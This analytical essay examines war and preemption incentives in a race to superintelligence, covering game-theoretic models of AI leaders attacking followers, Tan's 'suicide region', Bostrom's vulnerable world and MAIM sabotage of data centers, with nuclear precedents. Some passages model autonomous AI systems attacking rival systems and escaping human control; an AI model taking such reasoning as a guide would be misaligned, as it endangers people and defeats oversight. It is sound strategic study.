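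The commitment problem gives the declining side a motive for war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should keep the peace, because its relative power grows while it waits. They add that weak and rising states have gone to war anyway, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

It's hard to tell which side in an AI race is gaining relative power. While growth is accelerating, the leader can wait, but the follower has reason to attack soon. A leader whose growth is about to slow has a motive to strike while its advantage is greatest. Since neither side knows how long the fast growth will last, both could believe that waiting will weaken their position.

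### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

In a draft paper on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein consider a leader with this kind of temporary advantage. They reduce the contest to a comparison of times. They have in mind AI systems that pursue their own goals, but the comparison also works for systems that follow their owners' orders.

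Each system goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is acting in the world and is able to plan an attack or a defense. The follower begins its takeoff some time after the leader, and this delay is the lag. Once its takeoff is over, the leader needs a certain attack time to plan and carry out an attack, and the follower needs a certain defense time to protect itself. The leader's attack therefore comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower's defense is ready after lag plus takeoff time plus defense time. If both have the same takeoff time, it cancels out, and the leader wins if

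attack time < lag + defense time.

A follower's lag favors the leader. If the follower is six months behind and an attack takes four months, the attack arrives before the follower has finished its takeoff, however good its defenses would have been. If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even with almost no lag.

Nobody knows these times, so the model uses probabilities. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example of a safe follower, the average lag is 15, attack time is 30 and defense time is 3, in arbitrary units. Each follows a bell curve, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, lag plus defense time falls 12 short of attack time. The standard deviation of that difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4, so the leader wins only if the result is at least 2.75 or so standard deviations better than average, which has a probability of about 0.3 percent.

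That safety depends heavily on how long an attack takes. The last two rows of this table use the same method and the same standard deviations with faster attacks:

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defense time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 20 | 3 | 32% |
| 15 | 10 | 3 | 97% |

Cutting attack time by a third raises the chance of success about a hundredfold. The 0.3 percent figure also assumes that the lag and attack times are known fairly precisely. If their standard deviations were 9 instead of 3, the leader would have about a 17 percent chance of success even with the slow attack. Real uncertainty about weapons nobody has invented is surely wider than that.

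Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give another example in which the lag is probably months and attacking and defending both take days. They put the leader's chance of winning at 92 percent or more. These examples show how the model works, but they aren't forecasts. Its simplest version makes eight assumptions:

- The leader can attack but not defend, and the follower can defend but not attack.
- Each acts as soon as it can.
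- Both know which one is ahead.
- There are only two of them.
- An attack always works against a rival with no finished defense, and never works against a rival with one.
- They get one round.
- Neither knows what the other has decided.
- They can't bargain their way out of the conflict.

An even more important assumption is that an attack, by definition, permanently disempowers a rival who hasn't prepared a defense. The victim has no surviving submarines, hidden data centers or allies that could retaliate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that cybersecurity heavily influenced their thinking, which is why one attack can permanently disable a system and one good defense can stop all future attacks. They think a war between AI systems and humanity would look more like a conventional war and that other models would describe it better. The same objection applies to a war between governments, because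 the follower in the model has nothing to defend itself with until its AI is ready, whereas China or the United States would already have an army and nuclear weapons.

In the model, the speed of takeoff also makes no difference. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a project six months ahead of its rival. It takes nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader would finish three months before its rival's AI was driving most of its own improvement, which Bostrom thought would give the leader a decisive advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree only because their model ignores how much stronger one side is than the other. If greater capability makes an attack more likely to succeed, as it probably does, Bostrom is right that the speed of takeoff matters.

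In a more realistic version, the leader decides whether attacking is worthwhile. If *V* is the value of winning, *N* the value of leaving the rival alone and *F* the value of a failed attack, the leader attacks when its chance of winning is above (*N* − *F*) ÷ (*V* − *F*). Suppose winning is worth 100, leaving the rival alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 50 because the rival stops trading. The leader then attacks if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. A failed attack on a nuclear power carries a substantial penalty. If devastating retaliation makes failure worth −1,000, the leader needs a chance of about 96 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

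The follower is much less likely to attack in this version, because its attack has to beat the leader's defense despite starting late. Fearon's argument suggests instead that the side losing ground should strike. Both can be right at different times, because a follower with strong conventional forces may have a good chance against an unfinished AI project and almost none once the project has succeeded.

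### When failure is catastrophic

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a risky first strike is worth attempting in a nuclear standoff. It then argues that the formula's logic fails in a race to AGI.

Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. Success wins a prize *V*, failure brings a catastrophe that costs *D*, and the attacker pays a cost *I* either way. The expected value of striking is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. Tan treats the value of waiting as zero, since waiting preserves the peace. Setting the two equal gives the smallest prize that justifies a strike:

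*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

With *I* = 1, the required prize falls quickly as the strike becomes more reliable:

| Chance that the strike disarms the enemy | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 10,002 |
| 90% | 12 | 1,112 |
| 99% | 2 | 102 |

The middle column shows much of the reason to fear superintelligence in war. If a new technology raises the chance of a clean strike from 50 to 99 percent, the prize needed to justify an attack falls from 102 to 2, even if nobody's goals change. The last column shows how a defender could restore the old threshold. If retaliation becomes a hundred times as damaging, even a 1 percent chance of failure is enough to raise the required prize back to 102.

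Tan argues that this restraint vanishes in the race to build AGI. The dangerous move there is deploying a system, not attacking someone, and π is now the chance that the system is aligned. If it is, the developer that deploys first takes nearly everything. If it isn't, the disaster destroys both sides. In the case where the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

- for the developer that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
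- for the rival that waits, −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better than waiting whenever the prize is above *I* ÷ π, however large the disaster would be. Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 100, and there is a 50 percent chance that the system is aligned. Deploying first is then better than waiting once the prize is above 2, but it has a positive expected value only once the prize is above 102. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region." With a prize of 50, for example, deploying first is worth −26 and waiting is worth −50, so each side races to deploy even though it expects a net loss from doing so. A larger disaster widens the region, because it raises the upper threshold and leaves the lower one unchanged.

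Caution can make the race worse if developers trust themselves more than each other. In this example, a developer thinks it has a 60 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 50 percent chance. It should deploy first even if it gains nothing from winning, because it believes this reduces the risk to everyone. The more it fears a disaster, the stronger this reason becomes. Herd's worry that decent owners might strike to stop a crueler one follows the same reasoning.

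The conclusion depends entirely on the premise that the rival will deploy if you don't. The payoff for waiting includes the full risk of disaster only because the rival is certain to take that risk. Tan acknowledges this when he compares his paper with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In their model, developers choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan instead examines a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

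Relaxing the premise even slightly changes the result. Here is the prize needed to justify deployment in the same example, if the rival might also hold back:

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 0% | 102 |

The size of the disaster is irrelevant only in the first row. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back, a disaster ten times as large raises the required prize from 12 to 102. So Tan is probably right that fear of disaster won't restrain a developer who is sure that someone else will go ahead, but very few people can be certain of that. He also argues that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race, because everyone would merely learn that *D* is larger. That follows only if the disaster leaves each side just as sure that the other will continue.

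The same reasoning applies in reverse to nuclear weapons, because nuclear deterrence and Tan's race differ mainly in what each side expects the other to do. Tan's formula assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that a strike has a 90 percent chance of success, that failure costs 100, and that a side that waits may suffer an equally costly attack. If the chance of that attack is zero, the attacker needs a prize of 12. If it is 10 percent, a prize of about 1 is enough, and at 11 percent striking is worthwhile with no prize.

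Expecting a war can help cause it. Thucydides writes that envoys from Corcyra persuaded Athens to support them against Corinth, an ally of Sparta, by arguing that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Athens' intervention became one of the causes of that war.

Tan proposes making a developer post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, sharing alone would have to give the loser 49.5 percent of the prize to get developers to wait as long as is best for both. In a contest over who controls the future, it's hard to see who could guarantee that share after one side had won.

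### Bostrom's "safe first strike"

The incentive to strike first does not depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers future discoveries that would make it easy or tempting to devastate civilization. One class, which he calls Type-2a vulnerabilities, or "safe first strike," consists of technologies that give powerful actors both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to do so. He defines such devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

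Bostrom's argument concerns a world like the present one, where states can't prevent every dangerous act within their borders, no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people have a wide variety of motives. Nuclear weapons might have been a Type-2a vulnerability in that world if retaliatory forces had been impossible to hide or protect. Each superpower would then have had reason to strike in a crisis for fear that the other was about to. In Tan's terms, π would have been close to 1 for both sides.

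This category includes the two motives that the models treat separately. A government that can safely strike first might do so because it wants what its rival has or because it fears what its rival will do. Removing one motive may not remove the other. A generous settlement might satisfy a greedy government, but a frightened one would also want to know that its rival couldn't strike.

Bostrom describes a different danger, which he calls Type-1 or "easy nukes," in which technology lets a few destructive people devastate civilization. Herd's scenario moves from a safe first strike to easy nukes as the number of owners grows. By then, changing the payoffs for sensible owners wouldn't help much, because somebody may attack for no strategic reason.

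Bostrom's category describes what would make a technology dangerous, but it doesn't establish that superintelligence would produce such a technology. Superintelligence would have to give an attacker a weapon that could disable every force capable of serious retaliation, and good reason to believe that it would work the first time.

### Hidden survivors, uncertain leads and bargains

Hidden forces limit how reliable a strike can be. If an attacker can destroy everything it knows about, but there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has a hidden retaliatory force, its chance of success can't exceed 95 percent, however good its weapons are. In Tan's formula, the attacker would then need a prize of about 6 if its loss from retaliation would be 100, and about 527 if the loss would be 10,000. A hidden force deters an attacker only if the attacker suspects it exists. Owners who want to deter an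 attack therefore have a reason to reveal that they have hidden something, but not where. It is unclear whether anyone could hide enough from a superintelligent searcher.

Attacking without knowing who is ahead is also risky. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, an attack takes two months and a defense takes three. The leader's attack would succeed, and the follower's would fail. An owner who thinks it is equally likely to be either would put its chance of success at only 50 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add this uncertainty in a later version of their model and find that it makes both sides more inclined to defend. In Schelling's game, by contrast, uncertainty about a rival can cause a war, because the players must either attack or trust each other and can't build a defense. Uncertainty probably makes owners less inclined to attack if they have a defense that works, and more inclined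 if they don't.

More rivals also make it harder to win outright. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each rival and the chances are independent, it has about a 66 percent chance of disabling all four rivals in a group of five owners. In a group of fifty, its chance of disabling all the others is about 0.6 percent. By Herd's reasoning, a larger group is more likely to include someone who attacks, but that attacker is much less likely to end up in sole control. The result might be a long war, which none of these models describes.

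The largest omission is bargaining, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein deliberately leave out because they think both of Fearon's obstacles would apply. AI systems would have reasons to misrepresent their strength, and a follower that made concessions would have no assurance that the leader wouldn't attack afterward. If capability grows with time, the concessions might even give the leader the means to attack. They allow that a leader might keep its word if it had enough to gain from trade. Their assumption that bargaining would fail also affects what they recommend. If no settlement can hold, a leader that learns it is stronger mainly learns that it is safe to attack, whereas political scientists often argue that knowing each other's strength helps rivals agree on a settlement.

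## Would rivals attack before anyone got that far?

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could attack the project before the rival finishes it. Training takes months, the chips fill large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, and an unfinished system can do little to protect them. If governments reliably stopped projects at that stage, nobody would get far enough ahead for the contest in Herd's scenario to begin, but the attacks might start a war.

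In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology entrepreneur) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

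### The ladder of sabotage

A government might attack because of what it expects to happen if it does nothing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that a state with the only superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They add that America's allies, like its rivals, would have reason to stop the project because AI systems that design their own successors with little supervision might escape everyone's control.

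Rivals can apply pressure in steps. In *Superintelligence Strategy* the steps are roughly these:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how close it is to finishing.
2. Insiders and hackers sabotage the project covertly, for instance by tampering with its training so that the finished model is disappointingly weak.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centers' cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
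4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centers. The authors think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI, and the dispute becomes an ordinary military confrontation.

Escalation like this could easily cause a war by accident, so "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes ways to reduce that risk. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they won't tolerate and how they would respond. They would put large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a threat. Later they would add inspections, partly carried out by AI, and technical checks on where chips are.

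Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it's unclear whether the idea that rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter defending the idea replied that it is both, saying that states already have the means and the motive to cripple each other's projects and should keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a prediction that countries will use force to stop a rival's race to superintelligence. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's leading AI project, but successful covert sabotage would leave little public evidence.

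Wildeford and Delaney set out what must be true for MAIM to hold as a prediction, using China as the country that is behind. Superintelligence must bring something close to world domination. China must prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States must prefer giving up some AI development to war with China. If all three claims are true, both countries hold back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt the first because progress may be too gradual to produce a large lead, China could steal the leading model, and well-protected nuclear forces might still deter a country that had superintelligence.

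### Stopping a project instead of avenging an attack

Under MAIM, rivals act before anyone has the dangerous system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach with American action against Iran's nuclear program. Under nuclear deterrence, each side can own the weapon, and its rivals threaten to punish it for using it.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) work, and find each one missing or doubtful for AI. With nuclear weapons, everyone recognizes an attack, can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough weapons survive to retaliate, and the retaliation is almost certain to get through. The weapons don't launch themselves. Finally, everyone understands the first six conditions.

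Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these objections don't apply to MAIM. It doesn't require forces that can survive an attack, because the sabotage comes first. The victim doesn't have to identify the saboteur either, since the prospect of sabotage discourages the project no matter who would carry out the sabotage.

That reply is right about surviving forces, but a saboteur still has a harder intelligence problem than a nuclear power. The destruction of a city by a bomb is obvious without spies, but a saboteur must know what its rival is about to build. The victim also needs to know who attacked it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI agents. A victim of anonymous sabotage might therefore retaliate against the wrong country.

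### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a more basic problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A state that halts its AI program loses about as much as it would if it continued and a rival wrecked the program, so the threat of an attack gives it little reason to halt. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of losing control of AI, similarly argued that sabotage wouldn't hurt a determined state enough to deter it.

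An invented example shows when the threat of sabotage would work. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to its developer, the project costs 20, and rivals have a probability *q* of wrecking it. Going ahead is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 20 and halting is worth nothing, so the developer halts only if *q* is above 80 percent. If rivals who wrecked the project also did further damage worth 30, perhaps through sanctions, the threshold would fall to about 62 percent. A threat to destroy the project therefore has to be very reliable unless it also includes some punishment.

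Hendrycks and Khoja think the regime would help even if the threat didn't stop the race. Rivals would show a developer how serious they were by increasing their interference. If they reserved the worst sabotage for the riskiest methods, the developer might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept protecting its project and refusing to talk, other states would have good evidence of hostile intent.

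Spending on protection could instead lead a developer to continue a project it would otherwise halt. Suppose rivals have an 85 percent chance of wrecking the unprotected project, so that it is worth −5 and the developer halts. If spending another 30 on protection cuts that chance to 40 percent, the project is worth 10 and the developer goes ahead. Protection is also poor evidence of hostility, because the measures a company needs to keep its model from thieves and terrorists also protect it against saboteurs.

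### Where would the line be?

Hendrycks and his coauthors most want to draw a line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. AI that merely assists human researchers wouldn't count. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads shows how hard this line would be to apply. The share rose quickly during 2026, but none of the work was fully autonomous, so the company had not crossed the line. If the share keeps rising, there may be no clear moment when a rival could say that it had.

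Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Each advance is too small to justify an attack, and a rival that waits for a bigger advance may wait too long.

Rivals would also have trouble seeing the advances. Satellites can photograph a data center, and its electricity use gives some idea of its size, but neither shows whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Anthropic chose to publish its index, but a government project would probably keep such numbers secret.

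Hendrycks and Khoja have two answers to this. The first is that spying and inspections can supply the missing information. They think security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable government can get what it wants, and that agreed inspections would let states enforce earlier and more precise limits. Lax security does help rivals now, but they would lose that advantage if the leader followed Aschenbrenner's advice to secure its work against China. Inspections need the consent of the inspected country, and the leader has the most to lose by consenting.

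Their second answer is that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". But everybody notices a blackout, whereas an AI company can cross a vague threshold without anyone outside knowing, and its own managers may disagree about whether it has.

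Abecassis warned that recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Training a new leading model takes about three months, which fits the second view better. But improvements that only required adjusting an existing model could come faster, and rivals couldn't respond until they noticed the recursion.

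### Could sabotage keep a rival from finishing?

A bombed data center can take years to replace, but the researchers may be able to resume their work if they have enough chips elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could move training to another site, spread it over many sites, or build data centers in places that are hard to attack. A cyberattack might do even less lasting damage than bombing.

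Hendrycks and Khoja think these escapes are mostly unavailable for now. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Determined states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take so much time and effort that its owner might fall behind competitors who didn't protect theirs.

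Their case is much stronger for a single company than for a whole country. An attacker that destroyed every data center OpenAI uses would still leave most American chips intact, and the US government could assign some of them to OpenAI's researchers. If the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, China would have to destroy about 86 percent of the American compute to make the two equal. Dispersal also makes complete success unlikely. If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten sites, it has only about a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten.

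A saboteur wouldn't need to destroy everything, because a delay of six and a half months would erase the American lead if Chinese work continued normally. The United States would probably respond with sabotage too, which would slow both countries. That would suit the defenders of MAIM, who hope only to delay superintelligence for some years while governments develop a more stable arrangement.

Theft might achieve the same thing more quietly. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's model is a kind of MAIM attack, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft has a drawback if the main fear is losing control of AI, because there are then two dangerous systems to control.

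Delay is also useful only until training finishes. A finished model is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies in many places. A later attack on the data center might destroy the chips the model needs, but it wouldn't destroy the model. An attacker who wants to prevent the system from existing therefore has to succeed before training ends, when there is weaker evidence that the system will be dangerous. Whether sabotage remains possible at all depends on how well the owner can hide the data centers.

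### The risk of nuclear war

The target of a MAIM attack may be able to deter it by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The Chinese government would have to weigh that risk before hacking an American AI project, and the risk would be higher still for a missile strike. It might decide that attacking was more dangerous than letting the United States build superintelligence.

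Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this risk. With or without the MAIM doctrine, a government that fears destruction and has no agreed way to respond may attack early, based on poor information. They expect known steps of escalation and regular talks to make that less likely. They also reject Rehman and his colleagues' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive". They think it fits the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that rivals who interfere are defending themselves.

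They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove the fear. But their own example of the power grid raises a problem. If the threat of nuclear retaliation has protected American infrastructure from serious cyberattack, it could also protect American data centers, which MAIM needs to be vulnerable. A nuclear power may therefore be able to deter attacks while it finishes its AI. Covert sabotage is the most promising way around this, because the victim may never be sure that an attack occurred. But a saboteur that limits itself to covert attacks for this reason will also find it harder to warn anyone that worse is coming.

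Either side could misjudge the other's resolve. The United States, for example, might dismiss a real Chinese threat as a bluff, continue the project and suffer an attack that neither side wanted. Wildeford and Delaney also expect domestic politics to make a settlement harder, because voters could see it as surrender to blackmail. Norms are another obstacle, because governments currently regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data center as outrageous. MAIM would work better if they saw an attempt at recursion as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments learn what is at stake, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

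### How states have treated rivals' nuclear programs

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they faced a sharp change in the balance of power. Nuclear programs are the closest precedent for a technology that governments expected to transform that balance, and states have attacked some rivals' programs and refrained from attacking others.

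The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it didn't use them to prevent that test. For most of this period it had very few, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people but would not, by itself, make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet armies could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe. Many American officials also found an unprovoked attack morally repugnant, and they thought they had more time. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before its detection became widely known, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

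That case shows that a monopoly on a new weapon may fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. It is weaker evidence about a leader whose weapons could disarm its enemy with little loss to itself, since the United States never had that option.

American officials came closer to attacking China. President Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance enough to justify the political and military risks of a strike. Planners couldn't be sure of finding every important facility, and China could rebuild. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided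 against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb on October 16, and the debris showed that it used uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected.

No disaster followed from letting China build the bomb, and within eight years an American president visited Beijing. But officials in 1964 were weighing a strike against the prospect of China having a few primitive bombs. They might have chosen differently if they had expected China to be able to disarm the United States within a year.

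On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which French companies were building near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make bombs to destroy Israel. Israel attacked before the reactor began operating, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, didn't retaliate militarily.

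The Osirak reactor never operated, but Iraq's nuclear ambitions grew. The political scientist Dan Reiter reports that the program grew from about 400 scientists and $400 million before the strike to about 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option before 1981 and that the strike produced a determined secret effort. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that effort. Defenders of the strike can still argue that Iraq might have had a bomb by 1991 if Israel had left Osirak alone.

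Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 went better for the attacker. Israel didn't officially acknowledge the attack for over a decade, which made it easier for Syria's government to deny that the building had been a reactor. Syria cleared the site, didn't retaliate, and as far as anyone knows didn't rebuild. Letting the victim save face can apparently reduce the risk of escalation, though Syria may also have held back because it was much weaker than Israel.

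Iran has faced nearly every step of the ladder. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists, claiming that Iran was close to being able to build a bomb. The United States then dropped its largest conventional bombs on the underground plant at Fordow and on Natanz, and hit Isfahan with cruise missiles. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

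An early American intelligence assessment suggested that the first campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Iran suspended cooperation with them. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, so the first campaign hadn't settled the matter. It had also reduced what outsiders could see of the program.

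These cases support the critics' claim that sabotage mostly delays a program and can push it into hiding. They also support the defenders' claim that states will use force to keep rivals from gaining a dangerous technology. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States attacked them. American governments considered attacking two much more formidable countries and decided against it, and China and the United States are both now heavily armed nuclear powers.

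### Data centers under fire

The war that began in February 2026 brought the first deliberate military attacks on private companies' data centers, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* dates the first attacks to March 1, when Iran used Shahed 136 drones against two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. The drones caused severe fires and power outages, and the firefighting did further damage. Amazon also reported structural damage. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, possibly by a drone strike nearby.

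CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive, affecting services from banking to consumer apps. These sites sold ordinary cloud computing to customers across the region. Losing a site that is training a model is a different problem, because training may require thousands of chips to work together for months. A developer that keeps recent copies of a partly trained model elsewhere can resume from them, but only if it has enough other chips.

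American and Israeli forces retaliated quickly, bombing at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5 (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). On March 11 a strike hit another data center, which was linked to Iran's Bank Sepah and held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard. Simanjuntak, writing for the Asia Society, reports that by the end of the month the Guard had declared 18 American companies in the Gulf legitimate targets because it suspected them of helping American intelligence.

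The attacks support MAIM's premise that data centers are vulnerable. Companies have built them to keep out intruders, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out, and the buildings offer little protection from drones and missiles. If relatively cheap drones can disable a data center, a great power could easily disable any that it could reach. The attacks also weakened the taboo that Wildeford and Delaney described.

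Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence that a government would attack in peacetime to stop an AI project. Iran was already under bombardment, so it had little reason to fear that hitting an American company's data centers in neighboring countries would start a war. A peacetime strike on a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be a direct attack on American or Chinese territory, and could start one.

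### Did a Washington think tank propose bombing China?

In September 2026, many people read in headlines that a former American official wanted to bomb Chinese data centers. The official, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, phrased the idea as an order. Wilkins (2026) had a more accurate headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but his opening reduced the idea to bombing the data centers "to smithereens".

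Stokes's recommendations in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, are more cautious, and none of the nine main ones is to attack anything. He wants the US government to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to develop ways to track progress toward AGI, put the subject on the agenda of talks with China, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

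Stokes does discuss attacks as options. In passages that Wilkins and TechRadar quote, he writes that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or hacking, and that hacking "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar changed "could" to "should". Stokes puts missiles and bombs last and calls them the most dangerous option, with the highest risk of escalation. He doesn't urge the government to bomb, but he does want agencies to seriously study strikes carried out before China has AGI, including which targets and weapons they would involve and whether they might start a general war.

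Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists in order to examine what would follow, and he makes no judgment about whether that will happen. Both news stories also misreport this, saying he assumes that AGI is inevitable. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but isn't yet the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. AGI might also arrive so gradually that nobody could tell when either country had it. If CNAS is right, a preventive strike would gain less than MAIM implies, and the right moment for it would be harder to identify.

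Chinese state media responded to the more alarming version. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* compares talk of such strikes to terrorism and treats the study as a possible preview of official policy, noting that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. Government planners would call a scenario exercise prudent, but their counterparts in Beijing could see it as preparation for an attack. MAIM depends on governments announcing their intentions in advance, and the response to one think tank's study suggests that other governments might badly misunderstand those announcements.

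### How likely is an early attack?

Specialists who have studied the question don't expect a preventive war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* identifies the conditions that make governments consider preventive attacks, applies them to three AGI scenarios, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

As a rough calculation, suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival's project will lead to domination, that a strike would halve this chance, and that the strike has a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. The strike would lower the risk of domination by five percentage points and raise the risk of nuclear war by five. Even before counting its other downsides, the strike makes sense only if domination by the rival would be worse than nuclear war.

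The answer changes if the government becomes convinced that the danger is real. If the chance of domination is 50 percent and a strike would cut it by four-fifths, the government should attack even if it considers nuclear war nearly eight times as bad as domination. So the same country might tolerate its rival's AI program for years, then attack it within weeks of receiving alarming intelligence, whether or not the intelligence was true. The risk of war could therefore be low on average but high in such a crisis.

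Rivals could attack most easily early on, when they have the least reason to. Today a great power could damage many data centers, but few leaders seem certain that the systems inside will decide who rules the world. By the time they are certain, the leading system may be finished, copied to many places and helping to defend itself. MAIM depends on a period when governments know enough to act and can still succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate that recursion would take months or years gives some reason to expect such a period, but nobody knows whether it would be long enough for a divided government to notice, agree and act.

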